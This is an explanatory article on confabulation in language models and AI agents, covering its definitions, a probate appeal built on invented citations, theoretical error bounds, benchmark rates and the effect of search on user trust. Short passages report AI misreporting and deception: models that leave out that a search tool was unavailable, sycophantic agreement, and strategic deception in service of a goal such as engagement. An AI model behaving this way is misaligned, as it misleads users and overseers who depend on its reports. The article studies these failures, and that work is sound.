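# Confabulation in language models and AI agents, and how visible errors change users' trust

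## What confabulation, agentic design and calibrated trust mean

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Chat assistants built on these models tend to answer fluently whether or not the model contains the relevant facts. When a model presents something false or unsupported as fact, researchers call this confabulation or, more often, "hallucination". The invented item may be a date, a scientific paper, a software function, or an action the system never took. Engineers want to know why this happens and whether newer designs do it less, while users have to decide how far to rely on a system whose answers are often right but sometimes made up.

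For example, Jeffrey Kotchka used AI research tools to write his opening brief in an Arizona probate appeal. He had no lawyer and was challenging an order that admitted his mother's will to probate and put his sister in charge of the estate. Judge Brian Furuya (2026), in *Dineen/Shibata v. Kotchka*, found fault with six of the brief's eight citations. Two of the cases did not exist. Others were real, but the brief cited them for principles they did not support, or misstated their rules or facts. Kotchka admitted at a hearing that he had verified nothing. His sister's lawyers had already pointed out the errors, but he had not corrected the brief or withdrawn the appeal. He lost, and the court ordered him to pay the legal fees that the bad citations had caused his sister.

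A catalogue that Furuya cites listed 1,751 instances like Kotchka's worldwide by July 2026. Why does a system that can competently summarise a long document also produce a fictitious court decision? Would a system that searched a legal database before answering have done better? Should Kotchka now believe that his assistant is useless, that it is useless only for case law, or that he was unlucky?

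### Confabulation and what it is not

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary guidance on AI risk, has adopted "confabulation" as its official term. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) applies the term to false content that a system presents confidently, and to output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts the system's earlier statements.

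The term "confabulation" comes from psychiatry. Patients with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, sometimes fill gaps in memory with coherent invented stories, which they typically believe. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the term describes a chatbot's errors better than "hallucination", which in medicine means perceiving something that is not there. A chatbot that invents a reference fills a gap with something plausible, without perceiving anything or intending to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) urged the same change in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, arguing that a more precise metaphor would help specialists and the public understand the technology.

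The case against "hallucination" seems stronger than the case for replacing it with "confabulation". NIST records the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines, but "confabulation", a word for a symptom of brain damage, is open to the same complaint. De Boer and colleagues themselves limit the likeness to observable behaviour, since a language model has no personal memories and no conscious self. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) consider "hallucination" too entrenched to replace.

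Researchers disagree about which errors count as confabulation, and this matters more than which word they use. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, limits the term to claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model given identical instructions names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the term in almost the opposite sense. They rephrase a question that the model got wrong, alter the instructions and vary the sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". They call it a confabulation only if no version does and the model never expresses doubt.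 The sotorasib error is therefore a confabulation under the first definition and a semantic illusion under the second. NIST's broader definition suits questions about trust better than either, because a user who asks once and receives one answer cannot tell these cases apart.

The broad sense of confabulation requires a confident tone. A model that declines to answer or admits that it does not know is abstaining, and Kim and colleagues argue that abstentions must be counted separately because an admission of doubt warns the reader to check. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% restricted the term to confident or plausible errors. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate confident error from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work. A published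 "hallucination rate" may therefore include answers such as "I'm not sure" as well as fabricated court cases.

Some other failures can look like confabulation to users. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of invented claims in long conversations, excludes errors of reasoning rather than fact, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and errors caused by outdated training data. A model that names last year's minister is out of date, whereas a model that has no data on this year's minister and invents one is confabulating. Similarly, de Boer and colleagues call a model "misinformed" when it repeats a common error from its training text.

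Deliberate deception is harder to separate from confabulation because the false sentence can be identical. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and complete the sentence plausibly. It may have learned about the mixed evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or the falsehood may serve an objective the model has, such as keeping the user engaged. Shi and colleagues call all of these "deception", a broader use of the word than most, but reserve "strategic deception" for cases with evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and selects its output for that reason. Researchers look for such evidence by changing the incentives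 to see whether the behaviour changes, reading the model's written reasoning, or probing its internal states.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) measures hallucination and lying separately. The experimenters told models to mislead, or gave them a role such as a salesperson who must sell at any cost, and asked questions the models could otherwise answer. The hallucination rate is the probability that a model fails to give a true answer under ordinary conditions, and the lying rate is the same probability when the model has a reason to lie. Nothing in Kotchka's case suggests a goal that inventing two precedents would have served.

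Researchers still disagree about what counts as confabulation. Liu and colleagues limit the term to cases where a model represents the world incorrectly. If a model registers its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident, they call that an incentive error. The distinction may well matter for fixing the model, but it makes no difference to the person reading the answer, so it makes sense to count both as confabulation when discussing trust.

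### Reference failures and content-grounding failures

Kotchka's brief contained two kinds of citation error, which call for different checks. In a reference failure, the citation misidentifies its source or points to one that does not exist, as with his two imaginary cases. In a content-grounding failure, the source exists but does not support the claim, as with the real cases he cited for principles they did not contain.

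Fan and colleagues give a subtler example of a content-grounding failure. A model claimed that SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper is real and its bibliographic details were correct. But SimpleQA's creators required questions whose answers do not change over time, so the claim was nearly the opposite of the truth.

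Searching a case-law database is enough to expose an invented case, but someone has to read and understand a real case to tell that it has been misused. Two postgraduate students who checked about 120 claims for Fan and colleagues needed around ten hours, because they had to understand each academic paper before they could judge whether it supported the claim. One type of failure can also fall much more than the other. When Fan and colleagues put research questions to GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, a model OpenAI has since superseded, web search cut reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims, but content-grounding failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A low rate of fake sources is therefore weak evidence that the remaining citations support the claims they are attached to.

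### What an agent does

An ordinary chatbot reads the question and writes the answer. In an agentic design, the model works in a loop: it plans a step, calls a tool, reads the result, decides what to do next, and reports when it judges the task complete. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, write the loop out formally. At step $t$ the agent has a goal $g$ and a belief state $b_t$, its working picture of the situation. It then

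- makes a plan from the two, $p_t = \Phi(b_t, g)$;
- turns the plan into an action, $a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$, which usually means calling a tool;
- receives an observation $o_{t+1}$ of whatever the action brought about;
- adds the action and the observation to its memory, and revises $b_t$ into $b_{t+1}$.

An agent bases every plan on $b_t$, its picture of the world, rather than directly on the world, so it can confabulate about its surroundings as well as about facts. Liu and colleagues describe an agent told to click the "Submit" button on a payment form whose buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent announces that it will click Submit and issues a command for a button that does not exist. They would call it a planning error if the agent had seen the right buttons and chosen the wrong one.

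The automatic checker that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard is itself a small agent and illustrates the loop. It takes one claim from a model's answer and writes a search query. The search returns five candidate sources, and the checker typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF from them. A planning model then decides whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, refines the query and searches again, for at most five rounds. The checker trims the collected text to the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in total, and a judging model gives separate verdicts on the reference and on the content.

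Agents differ in the parts that builders add to this loop. Search supplies documents that were not in the model's training data or that it did not retain. Code execution lets the agent calculate a result that a plain model would have to predict. Memory carries notes between steps and, in some products, between sessions. Some builders add a second model to review the first one's draft. A deep research agent is built mainly around search. It queries the web many times and writes a long report with citations.

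An agent with access to a case-law database could have searched for Kotchka's two imaginary cases and found nothing. To catch the real cases that were misused, it would also have had to read them correctly.

### Trust, reliance and how researchers measure them

The standard account of trust in machines is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which reviewed research on autopilots, industrial controllers and relationships between people. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, which trust "guides, but does not completely determine". An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. People also rely on machines they do not trust. This may be common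 among people in Kotchka's position, since Furuya notes that litigants without lawyers often lack convenient access to the databases that would let them check a citation.

Researchers usually measure trust with ratings. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with an adviser, rate their trust in the adviser on a 100-point scale, and rate how likely they would be to use the adviser again on a 7-point scale. The second rating measures an intention to rely on the adviser rather than actual reliance. Lee and See place intentions between attitudes and behaviour because people do not always act on their intentions.

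To measure reliance, an experimenter has to observe a decision. The usual method is the judge-adviser design, in which a participant answers a question, receives advice, and answers again. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered those again. The measures of reliance are whether a participant ends on the adviser's answer and how far the participant's confidence moves towards it. When the answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the participant moves towards the adviser's figure as a share of the distance between that figure and the participant's first answer. Someone who first guesses 100,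 is advised 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

Whether these numbers are good or bad depends on whether the system was right. Adopting its answer is sensible when the answer is right and overreliance when it is wrong, so researchers have to record how often the system was right as well as how often people followed it.

### Calibrated trust and a proportionate response to error

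Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capability, as in their example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

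They add that trust should vary with the particular function and moment, a requirement they call specificity, which matters a great deal for language models. Furuya makes a similar distinction in the Kotchka opinion, recommending AI tools for checking grammar and summarising documents but calling them "woefully inadequate" at supplying reliable legal citations. A user who trusts the tools equally for all these tasks will trust them too much or too little for at least some of them.

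Calibration also gives a standard for judging how people react to a visible error. Suppose a user's experience with an assistant is equivalent to seeing 20 answers, 18 of them right. The user should expect the next answer to be right 90% of the time. After one error the tally is 18 right out of 21, or 86%. After four errors in a row it is 18 out of 24, or 75%. Another user also expects 90%, but from experience equivalent to only 5 answers, perhaps a short trial and a friend's recommendation, so this user's tally starts at 4.5 right out of 5.

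| Experience behind the 90% | Before | After one error | After four errors in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 20 answers | 18/20 = 90% | 18/21 = 86% | 18/24 = 75% |
| Worth 5 answers | 4.5/5 = 90% | 4.5/6 = 75% | 4.5/9 = 50% |

This is the standard Bayesian rule for an unknown but fixed success rate. Both users saw the same errors and updated correctly, yet one lost 15 percentage points of trust after a single mistake and the other lost 4. A large drop is therefore not necessarily an overreaction. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. To tell whether a drop reflects this tendency, one has to know how much experience the user's earlier trust was based on and how good the alternative was. Slow recovery doesn't prove that a user is holding a grudge either. A user who initially expected 90% of answers to be right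 needs nine right answers in a row to regain that level of trust after one error, and 36 after four.

The rule gives every answer equal weight and makes no allowance for changes to the system, although old experience should count for less after a new version of the model arrives. It also pools all tasks into one tally. If Kotchka had begun with the 20-answer record, two sound citations and six bad ones would have lowered his expectation to 20 out of 28, or 71%. If that record came from other work, such as correcting his grammar, 71% is probably still far too high for the next court citation, because a tally for court citations alone would be two out of eight.

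## Whether confabulation is built into language models or fading as they improve

Users will need to check future assistants as much as current ones if confabulation results from how developers build language models, but they can give less weight to last year's errors if each generation confabulates less.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that confabulation persists. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers trace such answers to two stages of a model's development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, partly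 by rewarding the answers they prefer. They argue that pretraining creates the tendency to confabulate and that post-training fails to remove it because of how the field grades its models. A revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

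False sentences in the training text explain some errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would err even if every sentence it learned from were true. Their proof links writing to judging. A base model assigns a probability to every possible text, so anyone can use it as a judge, by accepting the texts it rates as likely and rejecting the others. If this judge often fails to tell valid statements from false ones, the same model must also write false ones. The bound uses these terms:

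- $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of plausible texts that are valid, and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible texts that contain an error. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that a text the model writes belongs to $\mathcal{E}$.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the judge's error rate on a test in which half the texts are valid ones, drawn as in training, and half are random errors. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.
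- $\delta$ concerns the texts the judge accepts, taken as a group. It is the gap between how often the model writes texts from that group and how often they occur in the language it is learning.

The result is

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

Both subtracted terms are usually small. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is about 0.5%. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of statistical calibration, like that of a weather forecaster whose average forecast chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. Pretraining tends to shrink $\delta$ because, when $\delta$ is large, scaling the whole group's probability up or down would improve the model's predictions.

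The factor of 2 comes from how the test is composed. Each error that the judge wrongly accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice as high. The judge wrongly rejects valid texts when the model gives them too little probability. If $\delta$ is small, the missing probability cannot all have gone to accepted texts, so most of it must have gone to errors that the judge also rejects.

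A model can judge the spelling of words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so if someone's birthday never appears in the training text, nothing there favours the right date over the others. To estimate how often a model will face such a question, Kalai and colleagues borrow a method from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, 20 of which belong to species recorded only once. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. The share of one-off facts indicates how much is missing from the training text, even if the model has memorised those facts themselves.

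Let $\mathrm{sr}$ be this share of one-off facts, $N$ the number of training examples and $m$ the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The second bound then holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

For birthdays, with $\mathrm{sr}$ at 20% and $\delta$ at zero, the bound implies an error rate of at least about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million. The bound can't be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate stays close to $\mathrm{sr}$. Country capitals appear so often in training data that their $\mathrm{sr}$ is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

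Invented papers and court cases fit this account less well. Authors, catalogues and other publications mention most published work many times, so few references should be one-off facts. Yet chatbots are notorious for making up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Better models can reduce errors of this kind. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kotchka's two invented cases are therefore probably not errors that the theorem makes unavoidable.

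### Why post-training does not remove them

Post-training reduces confabulation, and Kalai and colleagues try to explain why it doesn't eliminate it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score an abstention below a passable answer with invented details.

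Developers use accuracy scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the company's GPT-5-mini because it answers almost every question. But it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors.

Taking points away for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 3 and an abstention scores 0. For a model that is 60% confident, a guess is worth

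$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = 0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6,$$

so abstaining is better. At 80% confidence the guess is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the model should answer. With a penalty of $L$ points, guessing pays when the chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9.

No single penalty suits every use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. They tried this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with four leading models of late 2025, along with a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree.

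When the question included no penalty, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28 to 9 per 100 questions, but it also cut right answers from 71 to 61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question included the scoring rules, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining earned nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

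However, stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered.

The arithmetic shows that common tests reward guessing, but not that the tests caused the guessing. Kalai and colleagues changed the instructions given to models that were already trained, whereas settling the causal claim would require training two otherwise identical models under different grading schemes and comparing how often they confabulate. The incentive explanation seems plausible because developers compete on these scores, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the bound.

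### What the bound leaves open

Kalai and colleagues think confabulation is inevitable only for base models. A program that used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never confabulate. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, gives the same reason, that models can abstain when uncertain.

The bound applies to a model that answers as readily as the people who wrote its training text. It places no limit on a model that abstains more often, because abstaining raises $\delta$. Suppose again that 20% of the birthdays in the training text are one-off facts, and that a model replies "I don't know" about every birthday it has not seen. Real text contains dates for those people and the model never produces them, so $\delta$ is also about 20%. Subtracting it from $\mathrm{sr}$ leaves a guaranteed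 error rate of about zero.

Post-training can make a model less calibrated, so the bound may no longer apply. GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but much less so after reinforcement learning. Poor calibration removes the guarantee of errors without necessarily reducing them. A model can be poorly calibrated because it abstains whenever it lacks the facts or because it is overconfident, and only abstaining reduces confabulation.

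Better knowledge alone cannot eliminate confabulation. OpenAI points out that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. A model that never confabulates must therefore sometimes decline to answer, and it needs some internal signal of when to do so.

### How a model settles on an answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such a sign inside ten open models from five families. The models have 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which makes them far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The questions came from three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable items. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definitive answer, some come with a passage that does not contain the answer, and others need several documents, one of which the source collection leaves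 out.

Before a model writes anything, it scores every possible first word. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score for a word that opens an answer, such as the start of "According to", and subtracted the highest score for a word that opens an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference favours answering, and a negative one favours abstaining. The sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

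The margin shows that the models contain some information about whether a question has an answer. When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, averaged over all models and collections. But the margin still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

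To find which components affect whether a model answers or abstains, the researchers gave each component an adjustable strength and tuned all the strengths together. They did this once with pressure to keep every component on, and again with pressure to turn every component off. Components whose strengths did not follow the pressure mattered to the decision, and these made up about 5% of the total in the median model. Those that favour answering tend to sit in earlier layers. Those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the tendency to answer that has already built up.

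Interventions support part of this account. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the abstaining components up to threefold, the share of unanswerable questions the models answered fell from about 30% to 20%. But needless abstentions on answerable questions rose by about as much, from 32% to about 42%. Even thousandfold amplification did not stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

Switching off the components that favour answering had mostly the opposite of the expected effect, with far more cases flipping from abstaining to answering than the other way. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also carry much of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions.

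A small classifier trained on these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, about 12 percentage points more often than the models' own margin did, and it cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. It also outperformed the margin on two collections that were not in its training data. The models evidently contained information about when to abstain that they did not use, so engineers can correct at least some confabulation without teaching the models new facts.

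All of this evidence concerns questions that have no answer, or none in the material supplied. The question about Kalai's birthday has an answer, but the model does not know it. A model could detect that a passage lacks the relevant sentence and still fail to detect a gap in its own memory, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether models detect such gaps.

### Rates without search across model generations

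The broadest recent evidence on gaps in memory comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's test, in which models answer 6,000 difficult questions from memory. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero.

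Rising scores on the AA-Omniscience test are strong evidence that confabulation is fading, at least on hard factual questions. When the test appeared in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By late 2026 the top score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 67, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores.

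The company's "hallucination rate" is easier to misread because it is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. For every 100 questions, it therefore got 57 right and 37 wrong, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on 6. Its hallucination rate was 86% (37 out of 43), although only 39% of its answers (37 out of 94) were false.

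A model can lower the rate by abstaining more, and Google's models seem to have done so. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both had a rate of 88%. In early 2026 Artificial Analysis measured a rate of only about 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although its accuracy was almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's (55% against 56%). Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have since reached 4%, so each gave wrong answers to at most about 4 questions in 100. Neither made the top three on net score, which implies that each left roughly a third of the questions or more without a full answer.

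OpenAI's rate first rose to 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). A model can evidently learn to guess less without answering fewer questions correctly.

Anthropic's recent models improved mainly by answering more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's lead in June chiefly to higher accuracy. Its successor, Fable 5.1, attempted 93.4% of the questions and was slightly more accurate, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 also answered more often when unsure, which raised its rate to 50%. The accuracy and net score that Artificial Analysis published in August for Opus 5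 at its highest effort setting imply a rate of 62%.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Wrong, as share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 24 | 15 | 62% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64% | 25% |
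| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |

The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. By that measure, Fable 5.1 is about as reliable as Fable 5 when it answers, although their published rates differ by nine points. Fable 5.2 is much more reliable, and its published rate understates the improvement, but about one in eight of its answers on this test was still wrong.

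MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in September, which Artificial Analysis put at 1%. When it didn't give the right answer, it almost always abstained instead of giving a wrong one. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0%, so a low rate does not require any correct answers. Among models with public weights, accuracy rises strongly with size. This leaves larger models fewer questions to confabulate about, but size alone does not make them abstain on the rest.

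Other differences between tests make their rates hard to compare. HalluHard scores each claim separately, so one answer can contain several errors. Tests also vary in difficulty, and questions chosen to trip up the best models will give far higher rates than everyday use. Effort settings affect the rates too, and results listed under one model's name can include another model's answers. Anthropic's Fable models pass some safety-flagged questions to an older Claude model, which happened in about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis ran its wider set of tests on Fable 5.

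Kalai and colleagues argued that separate tests of confabulation would change little while the main leaderboards rewarded guessing. At least one main leaderboard has since changed. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that Artificial Analysis's overall index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the rate in the table. On those weights, a model with 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate gains from a guess only if its chance of being right is above about 77%, close to the threshold that a 3-point penalty for wrong answers would set. The formula works badly for a model as accurate as Fable 5.2. If that model replaced one of its abstentions with a right answer, its index would fall slightly, because its 12 errors would be out of 20 questions not answered correctly instead of 21.

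## The case that agents confabulate less

AA-Omniscience tests models without tools, but many assistants can now search the web and run code. People who expect agents to confabulate less argue that such a system rarely has to guess. It can look up a birthday, or run a one-line program to count the letters in a word. On this view, error rates measured without tools are a poor guide to how an assistant performs with them.

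The theory of Kalai and colleagues fits this view well, since their bound comes from facts too rare in the training text to learn. Once a web page containing such a fact is in the prompt, the model only has to find the fact and copy it. Copying, like spelling, follows a pattern that models learn well.

Fan and colleagues argue that search does not eliminate confabulation, contrary to what they call a common belief. But their experiments are also the best evidence of how much search helps.

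### From a question to a cited answer

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factual tests from Google, includes a question about the drug with the code DB11978 in the database DrugBank: in which month of 2017 did the European Medicines Agency give it orphan designation, a status for treatments of rare diseases? The answer is October. A model without tools has to recall which drug has that code and then when it got the designation. If it guesses the month, it will be right about one time in twelve, and a wrong answer will read as fluently as the right one.

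An agent could answer the question as follows:

1. The model judges that it needs to search and writes a query containing the code. This step removes no errors by itself, but the rest depend on it.
2. A search engine returns links and extracts, and the software around the model adds them to the prompt. It no longer matters whether the fact was rare in the training text, or whether someone published it after training ended.
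3. The model reads the drug's name in an extract. This avoids errors caused by imprecise memory, such as confusing the code with a similar one.
4. The model searches again, using the name and "orphan designation". A model without tools that misremembered the drug would go on to give the date for the wrong one, whereas the agent's second query uses a name it has just read.
5. The model finds the month, writes the answer and attaches the link. Because the link comes from the search engine, the model does not have to compose a reference from memory, which is how most reference failures arise.
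6. If the results mention no designation, the model has evidence that it should abstain or keep looking.

A content-grounding failure can still occur at the fifth step, because the model can attach a real link to a claim the page doesn't fully support. It can also pick the wrong page or misread the right one.

Misreading a short, clear result is probably uncommon in the best models. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen models in simulated grid worlds, chess games and computer terminals, where the experimenters knew the true state of each environment. The leading models reported what they had directly observed almost without error, but they still made mistakes about earlier observations and what an action would cause. When a statement in the environment conflicted with what a model had observed, the models consistently favoured the statement, which could be a problem for agents that read unreliable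 web pages.

The decision to search may be less reliable. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, including real artworks by little-known artists and artworks that did not exist. The models abstained more often on the invented works than on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves some traces in the training text, which make the model more likely to guess, while an invented one leaves none. If the same traces also make a model less likely to search, it will skip the search in the cases where it would help most.

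A search can also fail, and the user needs to know when it has. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models' final messages failed to mention that the search tool was unavailable, on tasks that normally require it. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour.

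For some questions, such as counting letters, running code is a more direct check than search. It can also expose invented software. If a model calls `pandas.read_jsonl`, a plausible name for a function that pandas does not have, the program stops with an error. An agent that runs its code before answering can read the error and correct the call, whereas a chatbot would leave the user to discover the mistake.

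### Short questions with search

Search works very well on questions with a single, well-documented answer. On SimpleQA, Fan and colleagues report an accuracy of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview, an earlier OpenAI model built for search, and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search. An estimated 3% of the test's questions are faulty, so 95% is close to the highest score a model could achieve. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a strong model for its time, scored 72.1% from memory on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test. Differences between the models and question sets probably explain only part of the 23-point gap between GPT-5-thinking and Gemini 3 Pro.

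The FACTS tests cover more models. Cheng and colleagues gave 15 models 2,104 questions to answer from memory and 1,884 to answer with search. Every model used the same search engine, and the models averaged between three and five searches per question. All 15 gave a larger share of right answers and a smaller share of wrong ones on the search questions. The table shows five of them. Its figures for wrong answers are the share left after subtracting right answers and abstentions.

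| Model | Memory: right | Memory: wrong | Memory: abstained | Search: right | Search: wrong | Search: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 34.9% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 23.5% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 55.5% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 22.5% |

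The difference between a model's scores on the two parts doesn't measure the effect of search, because the parts use different questions. Cheng and colleagues made both parts difficult, in different ways. For the memory part, they kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer without search. For the search part, they dropped questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, and chose some of the rest because earlier Gemini models had failed on them even with search. The search questions often need several steps and the models still did better on them, so the scores are good evidence that search reduces wrong answers, but not of how much it reduces them.

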